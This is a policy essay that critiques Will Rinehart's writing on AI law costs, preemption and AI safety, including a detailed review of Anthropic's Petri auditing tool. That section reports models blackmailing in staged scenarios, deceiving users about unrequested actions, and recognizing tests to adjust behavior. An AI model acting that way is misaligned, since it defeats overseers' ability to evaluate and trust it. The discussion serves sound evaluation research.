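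The best cost evidence in the article comes from California's agencies. The university's health system expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards, and the state's analysis found that all state agencies together could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agencies know their own software better than a chatbot does, though they have some reason to guess high when they may need a bigger budget.

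The model-based totals are much less reliable. Rinehart reported ten-year costs of up to $8.3 million for a single company, but the highest first-year cost was $132,000. Even if a company spent twice that every year, its ten-year total would be only $2.6 million. He used the same discounting method as in March, so the tenfold error has probably recurred. That would affect his main example, a community bank that gives up automated credit scoring because compliance would cost $3 million. If compliance cost $300,000 over ten years instead, the bank might keep it.

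He estimated that the bill could cost the economy trillions even if only 5% of businesses had to comply. He added that he did not want to "dwell too much" on these numbers, which he said were sure to be higher than the actual impact. They were so uncertain that he would have done better to leave them out.

### Preemption and the case for state laws

Rinehart favors narrow preemption, but in his articles on the cost of AI laws he argues against particular bills without specifying which state laws Congress should override. When he introduced AI Policy Hub, he counted state governments among the legitimate channels through which Americans can contest new technology, which suggests that he does not want to exclude states from AI policy altogether.

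Other supporters of preemption go further. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, a 2026 opinion piece in Fortune, compares AI with aviation and pharmaceuticals, which federal rules already govern, and argues that state laws protect big companies from start-ups that can't afford to comply. Rinehart makes the same point about start-ups. The argument is plausible because a fixed cost is harder for a small company to afford, but whether it holds depends on how many small companies a law covers.

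Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warns that California's rules will cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year and make a coffee shop owner hesitate to use AI. The figure closely matches the agency's estimate of a small business's ongoing costs, but that estimate covers the whole package, most of which is cybersecurity audits. Few coffee shops would meet the law's thresholds for coverage. Nearly half of the covered businesses qualify through annual revenue above about $28 million, and the rest meet other thresholds.

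Supporters of state laws point to the harm that automated decisions can do. In comments on California's draft, ACLU California Action (2025) and other rights groups argued that algorithms can magnify threats to people's rights, health and safety unless the law provides strong protections. They wanted stronger rules, but the agency later cut the draft back. When software wrongly turns someone down for an apartment, that person suffers a real loss, but neither the official study nor Rinehart estimates its cost.

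The two sides also disagree about how much state regulation there is. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) quotes Dean Ball, then a White House technology official, as saying that only a few dozen of more than 1,000 state AI bills were substantive regulation. *The State of State AI 2025* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) tracked 210 bills aimed at industry, many of which never became law. *Patchwork or Consensus?*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reviewed state laws and rejected the administration's description of them as a "dire" patchwork. It praised a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, that would let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers.

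AI Policy Hub could eventually help settle this. It tracks bills and charts employment, wages, productivity and investment in industries that AI may affect. When Rinehart launched it in April 2026, he listed current laws and court cases among its gaps. A state-by-state list of the legal duties in force would be far more useful than a count of bills.

It would also help with a question that Rinehart's cost estimates leave open, which is how much more a company spends to comply with a second or third state's law after the first. That figure matters because preemption saves money only where companies would otherwise have to repeat similar work. A duty that is too expensive in a state law would also be too expensive in a federal one, which would apply to many more businesses. The extra cost may be modest for risk assessments, because California's final rules let a business reuse one it has prepared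 for another state if it meets California's requirements. The cost could be much higher where states define a covered system or a significant decision differently, and a narrow federal law would help most there.

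## His newsletters and his views on AI safety

Rinehart's cost estimates deal with what AI laws would require of businesses. He has written mostly in his newsletters about whether AI is dangerous enough to need such laws.

### Exformation and Techne

*Exformation* is his own newsletter, with the tagline "Tech policy from an outsider, inside the beltway" (Washington's ring road). Reletter's directory entry lists it as a free monthly Substack newsletter with 37 issues by June 2026, but gives no start date. A steady monthly pace would put the first issue in spring 2023, though he may not always have kept to it.

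The latest three issues listed there were about progress on AI safety, AI Policy Hub (his site for tracking AI legislation), and what language models imply for human distinctiveness. AEI also published all three on its website.

Rinehart also wrote Techne, a weekly newsletter for the online political magazine The Dispatch, until he paused it in February 2025. In the first issue, he explained why, unlike many people of his generation, he thought America's best days could still be ahead. He was still optimistic in the last issue, *What a Generational Political Shift Looks Like*. He thought policy on energy, AI and infrastructure was moving in the right direction, and he was glad that people were talking about technological progress again "rather than just regulation and risk".

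He was more guarded about Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting the federal workforce. He credited Musk with using the Treasury's payment system to drive reform. He believed no reformer had thought of that before, largely because so many laws restrict access to the data. But he wrote that "disruption alone is not governance" and that the cuts could easily cause large-scale dysfunction. He expected the outcome to depend on execution, but his own account suggests that DOGE's access to the data may have been unlawful, which good execution would not fix. Courts had already put a hold on DOGE's work.

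### Existential risk and the case for waiting

Techne also contains his most direct discussion of AI catastrophe. *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (Rinehart, 2024) describes about a dozen meetings he had with people who had recently come to Washington to work on AI. Many were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nearly all had come because of existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanent global totalitarianism. They generally assumed that a fast jump from human-level AI to superintelligence would mean a high risk of doom.

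Rinehart was skeptical and cited the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who objects that people announce a probability of doom without defining doom. That complaint is fair, but a clear definition would answer it. Rinehart also agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", since every specific scenario for the distant future is unlikely. This argument is weaker because, if AI could go badly wrong in many ways, the total risk could be substantial even if each one is unlikely.

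The people he met wanted to act before any harm occurred. Rinehart traced the economic case for this to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They showed that even a risk-neutral society, one that cares only about average outcomes, should lean toward caution because caution keeps options open. He replied that waiting also has a cost, a point Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made in 1994.

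A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 a year for two years, with a 10% chance of a permanent loss of 150. Using it at once is worth 20 − 15 = 5 on average. If people could find out whether it is safe by waiting a year, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so waiting is better. If the possible loss is 100 instead, using it at once is worth 10 and waiting is still worth 9, so using it at once is better. And if people would learn nothing by waiting, using it at once is better even when the possible loss is 150. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how much people can learn about a technology before they use it.

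Rinehart went further than this argument requires. He wrote that if advanced AI reduces mortality, "we should be willing to bear even large existential risks", but he didn't say how large. How much risk is acceptable depends heavily on whose interests count, because longer lives would benefit people alive when the technology arrives, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

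### A race toward alignment

In the spring of 2026, after a panel at the University of Chicago, an audience member told Rinehart that AI companies were in a race to the bottom on safety, meaning that competition to release more capable models would push them to skimp on testing. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) replied that the same competition has given companies a powerful reason to build better tools for alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Some of these tools make alignment measurable, so developers can work on it as an engineering problem. Measured misalignment then fell during 2025. Rinehart concluded that people make systems safe by building them, testing them and correcting what goes wrong.

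He offers little evidence for the first step. Companies have a commercial reason to want models that follow instructions and don't lie to customers. But his main example, an auditing tool called Petri, came from Anthropic, which gave it away to everyone, including competitors. The release could be good for Anthropic's reputation, but it could equally reflect a concern for safety that has little to do with competition. Rinehart also wrote that Google and OpenAI had made significant progress while xAI, Musk's AI company, was "a different story altogether". All four companies compete in the same market, so competition alone can't produce alignment. The person in Chicago could still be right, since a company can have better tools and too little time to use them.

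### What the audits measured

Automated auditing uses one AI model to probe another. A researcher using Petri describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company and might use blackmail to protect its goals. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the software tools over a long conversation. It can also go back and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and researchers read the most worrying cases. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that developers can improve step by step.

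When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it reported a trial on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Overall scores for misaligned behavior ranged from about 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to about 0.44 for the worst models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their level depends on how many of the scenarios could tempt a model to misbehave, which is largely arbitrary. A score of 0.15 therefore does not mean that a model misbehaved 15% of the time.

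Anthropic called the trial "very provisional" and said that 111 scenarios were too few to cover many unusual cases. The scores are also hard to interpret, because some models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offense was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspected that they were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. A model's reaction to a staged plot may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary work.

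Anthropic also had an obvious conflict of interest, since it had designed a test on which its own model came first. The second version, in January 2026, partly addressed this by using auditors from two companies and judges from three. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

The January results support Rinehart's claim that scores improved. Anthropic tested each model in 362 conversations based on 181 scenarios, and newer models did better than their predecessors on most measures. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Earlier models more often gave answers that could help someone make dangerous drugs or plan a terrorist attack, and more often lied to users about what they had done. Grok 4, from xAI, deceived users unusually often. It took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

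Many capable models can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behavior, which is the most serious reason to doubt these scores. Anthropic tried to reduce this by rewriting the scenarios and adding a filter that made the auditor redo anything implausible. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. If the models had been behaving well only because they recognized the test, misbehavior should have risen as the tests became more realistic. For most models it stayed about the same, which is good evidence for Rinehart. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers relied on cases in which a model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested, and they had no firm evidence about awareness that models don't mention. Several models also took less initiative, probably because they missed temptations that were now harder to spot.

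Test awareness can also grow from one model to the next. Anthropic found that Gemini 3 Pro was notably more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to write that it was being tested, though still much less likely than recent Claude models. The third version of Petri has an add-on that runs tests with a real product's instructions and surrounding software, which should make the tests harder to recognize.

A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it scores well may end up with one that is good only at the test. Rinehart described this problem in 2019, when he listed reward hacking among the practical obstacles in AI research.

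Anthropic has reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail. In a 2026 follow-up, its researchers used Petri to explore many other kinds of simulated workplaces and still found concerning behavior. The lower scores probably reflect a real improvement in the behavior developers had learned to look for, but they are weaker evidence about failures nobody has tested for yet.

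### Wildavsky and mistakes that can't be undone

Rinehart's conclusion comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose book *Searching for Safety* describes safety as something a society has to discover. Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, with resilience, which means becoming better at absorbing shocks and recovering from them. He preferred resilience because each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier.

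AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) explains the reasoning behind this preference. It argues that nobody can remove all uncertainty, and that the same acts and objects bring both safety and danger, so avoiding one risk can create another. Parts of a system must therefore face risks for the whole to adapt to new dangers. The post applies this reasoning to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and objects that the bill relied on a government committee to choose the right safety measures. It also calls open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, a cornerstone of AI safety. Rinehart likewise supports open-source AI as part of the search for safe systems.

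Automated auditing is an odd example of resilience, because a company that tests a model in simulated situations before release is trying to find and prevent harm, which is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense. Petri's record therefore supports testing before release at least as well as it supports resilience, and it gives no reason to oppose a law that requires such testing. Rinehart could reply that a law might keep the tests from changing. Anthropic added 70 scenarios to Petri in about three months, so a statute that listed the original 111 would soon have been out of date. But lawmakers could address that problem by writing a flexible law, so it is a weak reason to have no law.

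Some failures may also leave nobody able to learn from them. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the standard version of this worry. An AI with superhuman abilities could use them to pursue any kind of goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity, intentionally or accidentally. Wildavsky's reasoning works when one part of a system can fail while the rest survives and adapts, but not when the first failure destroys the whole system. How much this matters depends on whether such a failure is realistic and whether smaller failures would give enough warning.

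Other writers share Wildavsky's preference for resilience but for different reasons. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks and that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI could make things worse. A later piece from the institute adds that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. But it also warns that governments must invest heavily in resilience or take more extreme measures later. Rinehart's essay proposes no comparable public spending.

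Rinehart recognizes the main weakness of his optimism, calling it an "open question" whether correction can keep up with capability, especially with models like Anthropic's Mythos, which was new when he wrote. He adds that nothing guarantees the trend of 2025 will continue when models become ten times more capable. But he argues that stopping because the next step might be dangerous would prevent people from gaining the knowledge needed to manage that danger.

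A pause in building stronger models would not stop research on existing ones, though. If what researchers learn from today's models applies to stronger ones, they could keep learning during a pause and would lose less knowledge than Rinehart suggests. If it doesn't apply, the falling scores of 2025 are weak evidence about the models that worry people most. Probably some lessons will carry over and some problems will appear only in stronger systems. In that case, the best argument for continuing is the value of what AI can do, and safety research alone can't settle whether to pause.

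### What language models imply about people

Rinehart thinks arguments about capabilities and safety tests are important but don't address deeper questions. In *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled*, Rinehart (2026) asked what remains distinctively human when machines can write and reason. He doubts that language was ever distinctively human. His best example is the sperm whale. In the 19th century, whalers' success rate in the North Pacific fell by 58% within about two and a half years of their arrival, which suggests that groups of whales passed on information about the danger.

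He continues that if machines can now write thoughtful essays, some of what we call reasoning may just be completing statistical patterns. He suggests that what makes humans distinctive could instead be will, moral responsibility and a first-person point of view, which Christian tradition places in the soul. This is an argument by elimination, and a materialist could just as well conclude that humans are less distinctive than they thought.

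In the same essay, he interprets the fear that AI will kill us as a projection of our own habit of exploiting the weak and fearing the strong. This may be partly true, but a fear can be justified whatever its origin. Even an AI without human vices could destroy humanity by accident while pursuing some other goal, which is the worry Cappelen and colleagues describe.

### Violence against AI

Some people have acted on such fears. In a Washington Post op-ed, Rinehart compared them with the Luddites but stressed that Americans today have lawful channels, such as courts and elections, that the Luddites lacked. He later concluded that disruption becomes more dangerous "when people believe they have no legitimate way to shape it". He stressed that most people who worry about AI are not violent.

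In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, puts more of the responsibility on government. She argues that officials have failed to respond to legitimate complaints and have grown too close to the technology companies. In the surveys she cites, 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about it. She also warns that treating local opposition to data centers as a security threat could confirm people's suspicions.

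Rinehart and Abrams agree more than they seem to, since both think violence becomes more likely when people feel shut out. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point likewise finds that attacks on technology tend to occur where people think the channels for redress are closed. Rinehart's list of open channels addresses only part of this concern, because a channel can be open and still change nothing. Abrams also has some evidence for his view, since fourteen states were considering a halt to data center construction while they studied its local effects.

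For workers, the relevant channel may be the workplace, since a right to vote or to comment on a federal rule gives an employee little say over how an employer uses AI. In Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a sympathetic history of the Luddites, describes the AI backlash as part of a long power struggle in which bosses use new technology to weaken workers.

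Neither account fits the attack on Sam Altman's home very well. According to Abrams, the suspect had a manifesto that described AI as a threat to humanity and listed AI leaders to kill. Bargaining rights would not have addressed that grievance. Abrams points out that democracy is slow, and that people who believe a catastrophe is close may feel they have to act themselves.
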